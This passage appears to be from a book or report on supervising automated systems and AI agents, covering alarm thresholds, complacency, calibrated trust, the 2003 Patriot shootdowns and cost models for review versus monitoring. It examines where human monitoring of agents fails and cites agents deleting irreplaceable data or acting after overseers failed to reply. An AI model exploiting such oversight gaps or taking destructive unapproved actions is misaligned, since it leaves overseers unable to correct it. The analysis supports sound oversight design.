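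But experienced people could not settle what to do even when they could talk for as long as they liked, so slow reactions can't be the whole problem. Dekker and Woods make the stronger claim that training and experience can't remove the dilemma. Their argument about the structure of the task is plausible, but one discussion can't establish it, even though the other incidents in their series raised the same three choices.

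A simulation with moving traffic gives some support. In *Effect of Free Flight Conditions on Controller Performance, Workload, and Situation Awareness*, Endsley, Mogford and colleagues (1997) had ten controllers handle traffic under four sets of rules. When pilots could change course without telling anyone, the controllers made seven operational errors, compared with six under the other three combined. Endsley and colleagues acknowledge that these numbers are too small for statistical conclusions.

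Their other measurements are more informative. When pilots had more freedom, controllers knew less about where aircraft were and where they would go next, and they rated their workload higher on some measures. Observers also rated the controllers' performance lower when pilots could deviate without permission, but the controllers themselves reported no difference. So an overseer may not notice that she is losing track. The simulation used the tools controllers already had, so better displays or more practice might have helped.

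A software agent is easier to supervise than an aircraft in at least one way, because the overseer can usually pause it. This makes it easier to intervene early, but the three choices remain. An administrator with 20 agents who sees one of them deleting archives has to decide whether to pause that one or all of them, and whether to correct a single command or take over the whole job. If the agent is halfway through moving a database to a new server, a pause may leave customers' records split between the two servers, and she then has to finish a job she hasn't been following.

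### Why a fixed alarm doesn't solve the problem

A computer could alert the overseer when some measurement crosses a threshold. Dekker and Woods object that somebody still has to choose the threshold, and that the alarm usually comes too early or too late. If it comes late, the situation is already getting worse. If it comes early, there isn't yet enough evidence to act on, and the computer has raised the alarm without the knowledge of the circumstances that a controller would use. The computer also does everything before the alarm and the person does everything after it, so they never work on the problem together.

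On the administrator's server, an alarm might go off whenever the agent deletes more than 100 gigabytes. It would interrupt her for a large, harmless clean-up but miss the deletion of the billing records if they took up only two gigabytes. Lowering the threshold to one gigabyte would catch that deletion, but also those of many worthless log files. Deleting the billing records is dangerous because there is no other copy, which can't be determined from their size.

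Automation can also hide a fault until it is serious. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains that an automatic controller may compensate for a growing failure so well that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. Dekker and Woods therefore suggest that the machine continuously show how much effort it is using to keep the process on target, so that the overseer could ask about the difficulty and step in before the machine reached its limit.

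They describe what happened without such information at Hoogovens, a Dutch steelworks that introduced automatic process control in the 1970s. Supervisors could see little of what the system was doing and didn't know whether their actions would interfere with its corrections, so they often let problems escalate.

The weakness of this proposal is that a learned agent may make a mistake without running into any difficulty. Deleting the only copy of the billing records is as easy as deleting a duplicate. Continuous comments would help more in a case like PocketOS, where the agent ran into a credential problem before it deleted anything. A message about that problem might have prompted someone to look, if the agent had then waited long enough for an answer.

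There is some evidence that agents stop more often when work gets harder. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its models, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments and that some of its questions may be unnecessary. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and 11% of stops were to request approval or confirmation before an action.

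### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and an operator stood by to take over. Designers automated because they considered people unreliable, but they left people the tasks they didn't know how to automate, which often included handling emergencies.

An operator who only monitors gets slower at handling emergencies. Manual skills and the ability to recall how the process works both fade without practice. Yet when she has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual. She also starts without a current picture of the process. Bainbridge reports that people who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what was happening, but an operator responding to an alarm may have to act at once, on very little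 information.

Overseers also have trouble noticing exceptions, because even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore need automatic alarms, but then someone has to notice when an alarm is broken. A traditional remedy is to make operators keep a written log, but Bainbridge observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

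Bainbridge also questions whether a person can check a computer that decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can. If the company installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, the operator has no obvious basis for overruling it. She calls this an impossible task. That seems too strong as a general claim, because checking a result is often easier than producing it. An administrator can't read commands as fast as an agent runs them, but can test afterwards whether the database still works. The administrator has no similar test for whether someone will need an old archive next year.

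Bainbridge's recommendation depends on how fast things go wrong. If shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down. If the process can safely continue for several minutes, a person can work out what is happening and shut it down by hand. For somewhat faster failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised often on a realistic simulator. When a failure takes only a few seconds, only a reliable automatic response will work, although a machine that acts because people are too slow can itself cause accidents. If no reliable response exists and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thinks the process shouldn't be built.

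The half-hour limit may not apply directly to people who watch AI agents. It comes from experiments with displays on which very little happened. An agent's log fills up constantly, and the overseer has to find one bad line among hundreds of good ones. Most users also weren't watching for long stretches in early 2026. Anthropic reports that Claude Code typically worked for about 45 seconds before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. Only about one stretch of work in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

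Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators so rarely get to practise. This probably applies even more strongly to people overseeing AI agents. An administrator whose agent has needed no correction for six months has not practised correcting it in that time.

### Complacency and automation bias

Complacency here means checking an automated system less closely than its failures warrant. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of empirical studies, concludes that it arises when people are doing several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. Both experts and beginners show it, and simple practice doesn't eliminate it.

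A main reason for using management by exception is to free the overseer for other work, but doing other work makes complacency likely. An administrator who answers support tickets while an agent cleans up the disk is in this situation. If she only watched the agent, she could give it more attention, but she would save less time and might run into the vigilance problem that Bainbridge describes.

The same review covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output or inaction without looking for contrary evidence. It can make people follow bad advice or miss a problem that the machine hasn't flagged. Missing a problem is the greater danger under management by exception, since the overseer may take silence to mean that everything is fine. The bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training and instructions don't prevent it, so telling the administrator to watch the log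 more carefully is unlikely to be enough.

Checking a reliable system less often can still be reasonable. If an agent makes one harmful error in 10,000 actions, reviewing every action would take most of the time the agent saves. But someone who checks a random 5% of its actions will see only about 5% of the harmful ones. The rest must stay recoverable long enough for someone to discover them another way, or the overseer needs a good idea of where errors are likely so that she can look there.

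### More auto-approval and more interruptions

Experienced users of Claude Code both approve less and interrupt more. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced ones. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent.)

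In Anthropic's interpretation, people move from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when necessary. It takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of "some form of active monitoring". That inference is reasonable, if limited, because a user who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. The interpretation also fits with approval fatigue, which gives people a reason to turn the prompts off.

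Part of the rise may reflect the switch to automatic approval. A user who approves each action can refuse a bad one at the prompt, whereas a user with automatic approval has to interrupt. If 20% of new users' turns and 40% of experienced users' turns ran with automatic approval, and both groups interrupted 21% of those turns and 1% of the others, the overall rate would rise from 5% for new users to 9% for experienced ones. The gap between 21% and 1% is probably unrealistically large, but a smaller one could still explain some of the increase. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

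Most of the common reasons people interrupted the agent have little to do with danger, just as Billings's pilots mostly stepped in because of route changes. Claude sorted the interruptions by reason. In 32% of cases people supplied missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Other users had received enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about the task. Some of the corrections may well have prevented damage.

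Like the refusal rate for permission prompts, the number of interruptions leaves out the failures that users missed. Suppose two developers each supervise 1,000 turns, ten of which contain a harmful action. The first interrupts 90 turns and stops two of the harmful actions, while the second interrupts 50 and stops eight. The first developer looks more active but has a hit rate of 20%, against 80% for the second. Anthropic's figures wouldn't reveal this difference. They also don't show whether an interruption came in time, because stopping an agent just after it has deleted a database counts the same as stopping it just before.

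Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. Yet Anthropic treats more interruptions among its customers as evidence of good oversight. Both patterns could be good signs, since the groups and the measures differ, but then the frequency of intervention can't measure safety on its own. Planting harmful actions in automatically approved sessions, as Anthropic did with permission prompts, would be a better test.

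Anthropic argues from these findings that rules shouldn't require a person to approve every action, and that what matters is whether people can monitor effectively and intervene. The experiments on approval support the claim about rules. Monitoring effectively and intervening amounts to the timing condition, and counting interruptions doesn't establish that users meet it. They may be least likely to meet it on difficult work. When other companies' software acted through Anthropic's models, people had some involvement in 87% of actions in the simplest tasks but only 67% of actions in complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the classifier sometimes wrongly reported human involvement.

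Only 0.8% of the actions in that sample appeared to be irreversible, and an overseer might have hours or days to correct the rest. But at that rate, an agent that took 200 actions would still take one or two irreversible ones on average. Claude also had to judge reversibility from the context of each action, which may not include the information needed to tell. The volume deleted at PocketOS had backups, so someone who didn't know where Railway stored them could easily have classified the deletion as reversible.

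## How accurately must overseers know where a system fails?

An overseer who can't check everything an agent does has to choose what to check, mostly based on where she thinks the agent starts to fail (its error boundary). This belief is called the overseer's model.

Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, write a person's model of when to trust a system as a function, *m: x → {T, F}*. For each input *x*, the value is T if the person trusts the system to get it right and F otherwise. Either judgment can be right or wrong, which gives four possible outcomes.

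| | Overseer relies on the system | Overseer checks |
|---|---|---|
| **System is right** | The work gets done with no wasted effort | She spends time confirming a correct action |
| **System is wrong** | The harm gets through | She can stop the harm, if her check is good enough |

Calibrated reliance means relying on a system where it is competent and checking it where it is not. An overseer who overestimates the system relies on it too often, and one who underestimates it checks it too often.

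The administrator from the earlier examples can decide which deletions to check without knowing the agent's exact error rates. Suppose she needs ten minutes to check a deletion, and her check always catches a mistake. If an uncaught mistake loses the company 50 hours of work, checking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 300. She should therefore skip checking log file deletions whether the agent gets them wrong once in 1,000 times or once in 10,000. But if she puts the chance of a mistake with old archives at 1 in 1,000 when it is really 1 in 20, she will skip checks that she badly needs.

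The more harm a mistake does, the rarer the failures an overseer has to know about, and rare failures are hard to learn about from experience. An agent that averages one mistake per 300 deletions will get through 300 deletions without a mistake more than a third of the time.

### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose the company tries two agents, and each makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 clean-up jobs. Agent A makes all its mistakes on the 80 jobs that involve files from systems the company has shut down. Agent B's mistakes occur at random. The administrator has learned A's pattern, and each check still takes her ten minutes.

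| What she checks | Mistakes caught | Mistakes that get through | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A: the 80 jobs with files from old systems | 50 | 0 | 13 hours |
| Agent B: 80 jobs at random | about 4 | about 46 | 13 hours |
| Agent B: all 1,000 jobs | 50 | 0 | 167 hours |

A third agent that made only 30 mistakes would be more accurate than either. But if those mistakes were also random, 80 random checks would miss about 28 of them, so the company would be safer with Agent A.

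Knowing an agent's error boundary helps an overseer only if she can see beforehand the features that make a job risky. The name of the old billing file didn't show where the records came from, so knowing that the agent fails on files from old systems wouldn't have led her to check it.

### Simple boundaries and incompatible updates

Bansal and colleagues tested these ideas in a companion paper, *Beyond Accuracy* (2019). Participants had to decide whether each object on a simulated production line was defective. They could accept an AI system's recommendation or work out the answer themselves. The penalty for accepting a wrong recommendation was larger than the reward for accepting a right one. The objects differed in features such as shape and colour, and the researchers controlled which combinations the system got wrong.

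People and the system did better together when a short rule described the system's failures, when the system failed every time the rule applied rather than only sometimes, and when the objects had fewer features to track. Few people will find a pattern that depends on three conditions and holds only occasionally.

In the experiment on updates, participants went through 150 rounds. After the first 75, the researchers replaced a system that was 80% accurate with one that was 85% accurate. When the new system failed in places where the old one had been right, the person and system performed worse together, even though the new system was more accurate.

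An update that makes a system more accurate can still make the system and its overseer less accurate as a pair. Suppose the old system gets 20 objects in 100 wrong, all of them blue, and the participant has learned to check the blue ones. If she checks perfectly, all 100 final answers are correct. The new system gets only 15 wrong, but they are all red. Until she notices, she keeps checking the blue objects and accepting the red ones, so the pair's accuracy falls from 100% to 85% even though the system's own accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%.

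Developers can train an updated system to make fewer new mistakes. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) describes a method that adds an extra penalty for mistakes the previous version didn't make. The new version keeps more of the old one's strengths, but it is generally somewhat less accurate than it would be without the penalty. An update can surprise one user and not another because they have had different experiences with the system, so the paper tries to fit the penalty to each user.

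Participants on the production line saw many objects, each with a few visible features, and quickly learned whether they had been right. The server administrator, however, may find out about a lost archive a year later or never, so her experience may not include the failures she most needs to learn about. The experiments are good evidence that the shape of a boundary matters, but people probably learn a real agent's boundary far more slowly.

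*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), from a research programme on explainable AI, describes a study with a richer task, a strategy game in which people commanded units alongside an AI. The researchers had planted a failure in the AI. It would stop attacking and only walk towards the enemy under some strange condition, such as an enemy in the bottom left quadrant while the player had an odd number of Marines. Players who understood the condition knew better when to switch the AI on, and they could lure enemies out of that quadrant so that the failure never occurred. These players may simply have been better at the game, which would exaggerate the benefit of understanding the condition. Still, luring enemies away to avoid the failure is only possible for someone who knows what triggers it, so an overseer with that knowledge can sometimes prevent errors as well as catch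 them. The paper suggests that a simpler and more consistent AI may make a better partner than a more capable one that is harder to predict.

### Lee and See on calibrated trust

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, argue that designers should aim for appropriate trust rather than more trust. They treat trust as an attitude that influences but does not fully determine whether people rely on a system. For example, a rushed administrator may rely on an agent she distrusts.

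In their account, trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Overtrust leads to misuse, in which people rely on the system where they shouldn't, and distrust leads to disuse, in which they reject help they could have used. Trust also has resolution, which is how closely it follows differences in capability, and specificity, which is how far it attaches to a particular function or moment instead of the system as a whole. An administrator who thinks an agent is right about 95% of the time may be correct on average. But if the agent is almost always right about logs and usually wrong about old archives, she can't use that figure to decide what to check.

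People base trust on what a system has done, on how it works and on what its designers built it for. How a learned agent works gives overseers little basis for trust, because nobody can write down its limits, so they have to rely on its past performance. They can therefore misjudge the agent when its tasks change.

*The Human Side of Automation*, an Army Research Laboratory report (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), summarises Lee and See's advice that operators should learn how reliable the system is, what causes its failures, and how the situation they are in affects both. The report also draws on earlier experiments in which trust recovered slowly after a failure. When a fault was systematic, operators lost trust until they understood the pattern, and then they learned to work around it. A failure can therefore make an overseer's trust more or less accurate, depending on whether she can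 find out what went wrong.

### What people expect of language models

When people see a language model get one question right, they form beliefs about which other questions it can answer. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan collected 19,000 examples of such inferences for *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), across 79 tasks from two large sets of test questions. The inferences were consistent enough for a computer model to predict, but they poorly matched what the language models could do. When the stakes of a mistake were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose to give them.

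A better model can produce worse results if people trust it with too many questions. Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses 20. People trust a weak model with only 20 easy questions, and it gets them all right, earning 20 points. They have good reason to trust a stronger model more, but they go too far and give it 80 questions. It gets 72 right and 8 wrong, for a total of −88 points.

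GPT-4's successors answer far more of the study's questions correctly, but people can still misjudge them for the same reason. People generalise from a system's successes as they would from a person's, and they will be wrong wherever the system's abilities are distributed differently from a person's. A more reliable system also gives them fewer failures from which to correct that impression.

People also misjudge individual answers. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers et al., 2024) compared models' internal confidence in their answers with the confidence of people who read the answers and the models' explanations. It used a standard measure of calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and compares the confidence in each group with the share of answers that were correct. If people say they are 90% sure of a set of answers and only 70% are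 right, the error for that set is 20 points. The error was much lower for the models than for the people, who were mainly overconfident on multiple-choice questions. The models' internal signals therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations did not convey it.

These studies used questions with known answers, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that change its environment. This probably makes it harder to learn where an agent fails, partly because a harmful step may leave no trace in the finished work. The survey by Salerno and colleagues is closer to this kind of work, and most developers in it believed they fully understood their agent, but it recorded only self-reports.

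### What the Army knew about Patriot

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. Patriot is an American air and missile defence system that tracks objects by radar and uses a computer to classify them as aircraft or as various kinds of missile. It can run under either of the two basic arrangements. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if a person authorises the engagement (consent), while in automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it (exception).

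*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an American system of the early 1970s that was meant to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything at that altitude during a nuclear attack would have been hostile. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, recounts that early studies found the automatic mode unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. When the Army first fielded Patriot, its guidance was not to use that mode.

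Ballistic missiles changed this, because they arrive too fast for a person to handle every step. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles. There were stories of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were shot down, and the Army was very pleased with the system. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode, but the warning had no effect.

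Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of operational tests had also shown the Army that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Software upgrades didn't fully fix the problem. Information about it never reached the crews' training or procedures, so they could go on believing that Patriot would not confuse an aircraft with a missile. Developers assumed that operators would make up for the classification errors, but no test checked whether they could. The organisation instead emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

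Electronic identification was another known weakness. Aircraft carry IFF ("identification friend or foe") equipment, which answers a coded radio signal to show that they are friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that the encrypted version performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many training exercises. GovExec's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that the Army, in a briefing on lessons from the war, said electronic identification had "low reliability".

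### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The pilot and navigator died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's account of the inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), lists a long chain of causes.

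The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. Their equipment sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal and got no reply. The crew fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed.

The computer's classification rules were broad enough to cover many kinds of anti-radiation missile from around the world, and a descending Tornado fitted them. The inquiry thought the rules should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit didn't indicate. A second, unencrypted IFF code might still have identified the aircraft, but the battery hadn't loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew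 relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider airspace.

The Ministry says the crew had about one minute to decide. Hawley's 2007 report puts the time at less than ten seconds. Perhaps the longer figure starts when the track appeared and the shorter one covers only the final decision, but neither source explains the difference. The difference matters because the inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. The crew might have had some time to wait if they had a minute, but hardly any if they had ten seconds.

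It is also unclear how automatically Patriot operated in Iraq. The Defense Science Board calls its operating protocol "largely automatic", while the Ministry describes a crew that decided to launch. If the crew did have to approve the shot, their approval added little protection, because they had learned to trust the classification. Hawley concludes more generally that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated.

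### The F/A-18

After Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second look before it fired again. They had batteries put their launchers on standby, which left the computers in automatic mode but with nothing to fire. According to Hawley's 2017 account, radar interference then produced the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare. But the computers were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for a ballistic missile and found a US Navy F/A-18, which the interceptor destroyed, killing the pilot.

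In Hawley's 2007 report and the Defense Science Board's account, the system had instead classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. Whichever account is right, the director either didn't know or didn't remember which mode the batteries were in. He was therefore wrong about who had authority, and he gave an order that would have been harmless in semi-automatic mode. The standby arrangement seemed to put a person back in charge of each shot, but it gave him only a switch that released every shot the computer had already chosen.

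An Army board recommended formally reprimanding the director because there had been enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight and says the crews in both incidents did what they had been trained to do. He has some stake in this view because he predicted trouble in 1992. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board independently mention that the crews' training taught them to trust the system.

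### How a very accurate system was wrong in 18% of its shots

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two (18%) were friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board judged the missile defence a substantial success because none of the nine missiles did any damage. It also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile.

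Those numbers explain how crews could misjudge a system that was nearly always right. The board estimates that some 60 Patriot batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations and two led to a shot, the system handled 99.9999% of them safely. A crew member who had watched it ignore friendly aircraft for weeks had excellent evidence of that. But he needed to know how often a target that the computer called a missile was really an aircraft, which was closer to one time in six.

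Both figures describe the same error boundary, but only the second helps someone looking at a missile symbol. An administrator has the same problem if her agent runs thousands of harmless commands but proposes to delete a whole archive only twice a year.

### Comparing ways to improve the overseer's model

A system could state its confidence in each answer, so that the overseer wouldn't need to learn where it fails. But the stated confidence may match the system's average error rate without showing which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) tests whether confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones by measuring how often a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one. Guessing would give 50%, and across various methods and models the results on realistic factual questions are mostly between 70% and 85%.

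In the paper's simulation, that figure is 71% and a quarter of the answers are wrong. To cut the error rate to 5%, the system has to withhold 52% of its correct answers. Of 100 answers, it would then give about 36 correct ones and two wrong ones, and hand the other 62 to a person. Of those 62, 23 would be wrong and 39 correct. This greatly reduces harm but requires a lot of checking, and someone who finds nearly two correct answers for every wrong one may start approving them without looking.

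Explanations help only if they convey doubt. In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who saw the models' ordinary explanations stayed badly calibrated, and longer explanations made them more confident even though the answers were no more accurate. A polished explanation with no sign of doubt may therefore be worse than none. Rewording the explanations to match the model's internal confidence improved people's judgements. This is easy to do, but it can't give people more information than the confidence signal contains.

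The game study and the production line give good support for practice with failures, since people there could learn a consistent failure if they met it often enough. The evidence from Patriot is less encouraging. The Army added incidents like those of 2003 to its training and taught crews how to question the system's classifications. The Defense Science Board had also asked for exercises with surprises. Hawley writes that similar incidents still happened in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. This suggests that people learn the failures they practise and not much about new ones, but it doesn't show that practice is ineffective, because the Army had barely lengthened the training and Hawley gives no rates from before and after.

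Notices of changed behaviour are the least tested of these remedies. If a notice says only that an agent has a new version, the administrator learns that her model of it may be out of date, but not where the agent now fails. In the example with the blue and red objects, she would then have to check everything or guess, whereas a notice that the system now fails on red objects would let her catch all 15 mistakes. A supplier can write such a specific notice only after retesting the new version, and only for the kinds of task it thought to test.

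Making the system fail more consistently is the remedy with the clearest experimental support, since both the shape of the error boundary and the compatibility of an update changed how well people performed. It is also the one remedy overseers can't apply themselves, though a company that buys an agent can get part of the benefit by narrowing the agent's job. An agent allowed to delete only log files has a simpler boundary than one allowed to delete anything, even if both use the same model.

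### Knowledge without time or power

An overseer who knows where a system fails knows when to check its output, but she still needs something to check it against. A Patriot crew with a perfect model of the system's failures would have known that a descending friendly aircraft with a broken IFF could look exactly like an anti-radiation missile. They would have had reason to doubt the missile symbol, but they would still have had to decide whether the object was a Tornado or a missile about to kill them. They had very little time and no good data link to resolve the doubt.

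An overseer also needs the authority to act on what she finds. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its approval, even in self-defence. This protected misclassified aircraft, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for such a request. A crew that correctly recognised a real missile might then have been unable to shoot it down in time, though this was never tested because no more missiles came.

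Knowing where a system fails is often more useful to the people who set up the arrangement, because they have time to act on it. Months before the war, someone who took the test results seriously could have narrowed the classification rules to the weapons Iraq had, or kept the automatic mode away from airspace full of friendly aircraft. Eight seconds into a nine-second deletion, it is too late to stop the agent, but someone who knew a week earlier that it might misuse a token could have given it one that couldn't delete anything.

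## Can the better arrangement be calculated?

Whoever sets up an arrangement can usually compare approval, monitoring and no supervision before the agent starts work. They can compare them by expected value, for example, which is the average result per action over a long series of similar actions. The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends on a few numbers that are hard to find.

### What a review is worth

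Let *p* be the chance that an action is harmful, *H* the damage a harmful action does, and *V* the value of a good one. If the agent acts without supervision, each action is worth on average

*(1 − p)V − pH*

Under consent, a reviewer stops a share *d* of the harmful actions (her hit rate) and wrongly refuses a share *f* of the good ones. Each review costs *c*, mostly in her time. A proposed action is then worth

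*(1 − p)(1 − f)V − p(1 − d)H − c*

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that consent is better than no supervision when

*pdH > (1 − p)fV + c*

The left side is the harm she prevents. The right side is the good work she blocks plus the cost of reviewing.

Under monitoring, the agent acts at once while a person or program watches it and prevents a share *m* of the harm, at a cost of *k* per action. If the monitor never stops a good action by mistake, monitoring adds *pmH − k*.

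Suppose one in every 1,000 actions by the administrator's agent is harmful and costs the company $10,000, while each good action is worth $10. The reviewer wrongly refuses 1% of good actions, and each review costs 50 cents. Monitoring prevents 30% of the harm and costs 10 cents per action.

| Arrangement | Harm prevented per action | Cost per action | Gain over no supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | $3.00 | $0.10 | $2.90 |
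| Consent, reviewer stops 80% of harmful actions | $8.00 | $0.60 | $7.40 |
| Consent, reviewer stops 5% of harmful actions | $0.50 | $0.60 | −$0.10 |

The 60 cents consist of the cost of the review and about ten cents' worth of good work that the reviewer blocks. Without supervision, the agent loses a cent per action on average, even though it is right 999 times in 1,000.

With these numbers, consent is better than nothing if the reviewer stops more than 6% of harmful actions, and better than monitoring if the reviewer stops more than 35%. With the testers who stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, consent would gain 76 cents per action, which is less than monitoring would gain, so consent is worth having only if the company can't monitor.

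The company could also use both. If monitoring prevents 30% of the harm the reviewer lets through, adding it to a reviewer who stops 80% raises the gain from $7.40 to $7.90. But adding a reviewer who stops 5% to existing monitoring lowers the gain from $2.90 to $2.65, because she costs more than the harm she prevents.

### A reviewer who tires

The two rows for consent could describe the same person, fresh in the morning and exhausted by late afternoon. Consent would be the best of the three arrangements in the morning and the worst by late afternoon.

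Milder fatigue doesn't change the ranking. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) uses a published curve in which the share of true cases that radiologists catch when reading mammograms falls from 78% to 66% over 100 readings without a break. At those rates, the gain from consent would fall from $7.20 to $6.00, which is still twice the gain from monitoring.

If the administrator's hit rate falls steadily from 80% to 5% over 100 requests, consent gains $365 over the day and monitoring gains $290. If she stops reviewing after 60 requests, when her hit rate reaches 35%, and leaves the other 40 to monitoring, the gain is $425. A calculation based on her average hit rate for the whole day would miss this option.

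A published formula leaves the hit rate out altogether. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates what share of an agent's actions should go ahead without review. If *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action and *r* the cost of a review, the best share is

*(r − h) / 2βh*

as long as this lies between 0 and 1. Here *β* measures how strongly errors spread through later actions that nobody reviewed either. In the book's example of a low-stakes agent, *h* is a third of *r*, and the company should review about a fifth of the actions. If *h* is larger than *r*, it should review everything.

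The formula includes the spread of errors, which the simpler comparison above leaves out. But it counts harm only from unreviewed actions, which amounts to assuming that reviewers catch everything. For the administrator's agent, *h* is $10 and a review costs 50 cents, so if the company followed the formula, it would review every action even if the reviewer stopped only 5% of the harmful ones, and it would lose money.

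### Learning when to defer

An agent could also choose case by case, handing a person only the decisions it expects them to make better. This is called deferral, and researchers have worked out how a model can learn it from examples.

In rejection learning, an older method, a model declines to decide a case when it isn't confident enough. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) argues that the person's weaknesses should matter as much as the model's doubts. Suppose a model for detecting skin cancer is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even less accurate on them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. The paper proves that rejection learning is the special case of its approach in which the person's expected loss is the same on every example.

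Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derive the best rule when all mistakes are equally bad. The model should defer whenever

*P(the model's best answer is right) ≤ P(the person is right)*

with both probabilities taken for cases that look like this one to the model. If the administrator's agent is 80% sure that an archive is a duplicate and she is right about such archives 95% of the time, it should ask her. If she is right only 70% of the time, it should decide alone. She may well do better because she remembers something that isn't in the files. The agent can't see what she knows, but it can learn from her past decisions that she is good at these cases.

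They also show that it can be a mistake to train the most accurate model possible and only then work out when to defer. In their example, the expert handles one of two groups of cases perfectly, and the model is too simple to handle both. Training it to do well on both groups may make it do badly on both, so it is better to train it for the group that the expert doesn't cover.

This form of the rule doesn't account for how much each mistake costs. Suppose the agent is right 95% of the time and the administrator 90%, so the rule leaves the decision to the agent. But if her mistakes are all needless refusals that cost $10 each, and the agent's are all lost archives that cost $10,000 each, her mistakes cost $1 per case on average and the agent's cost $500. This is a reason to use Mozannar and Sontag's general method, which allows for unequal costs and for a charge each time the model consults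 the expert.

The assumptions about the person are harder to fix. Madras and colleagues treat her as a fixed black box, and Mozannar and Sontag assume independent samples of her decisions. Both assumptions imply that her accuracy on a given kind of case stays the same however many cases she has already seen that day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer* criticises existing methods for treating experts as "static oracles" and lets accuracy vary with workload.

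In Madras and colleagues' setup, the person also makes her own decision after the model passes. Under consent, an overseer instead sees a proposed action and approves or refuses it, and automation bias may make her less accurate than she is when she decides independently. The experiments can't settle how much this matters, because Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used synthetic experts in several of their tests, including the one on chest X-rays. Their results show that a model can learn to work around a stable pattern of human error, but not that overseers' errors follow such a pattern.

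### When the person doesn't answer

Deferral also assumes that someone replies. Around 2000, a research group at the University of Southern California gave its members software assistants that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer people for talks. The first version, described in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002), learned from each user when to ask and when to decide alone. If it asked and the user didn't reply, it waited indefinitely while colleagues sat in the meeting room.

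The developers then had the assistants decide after five minutes. One of them wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he didn't want to give. A third, which had learned a rule for delaying meetings, postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

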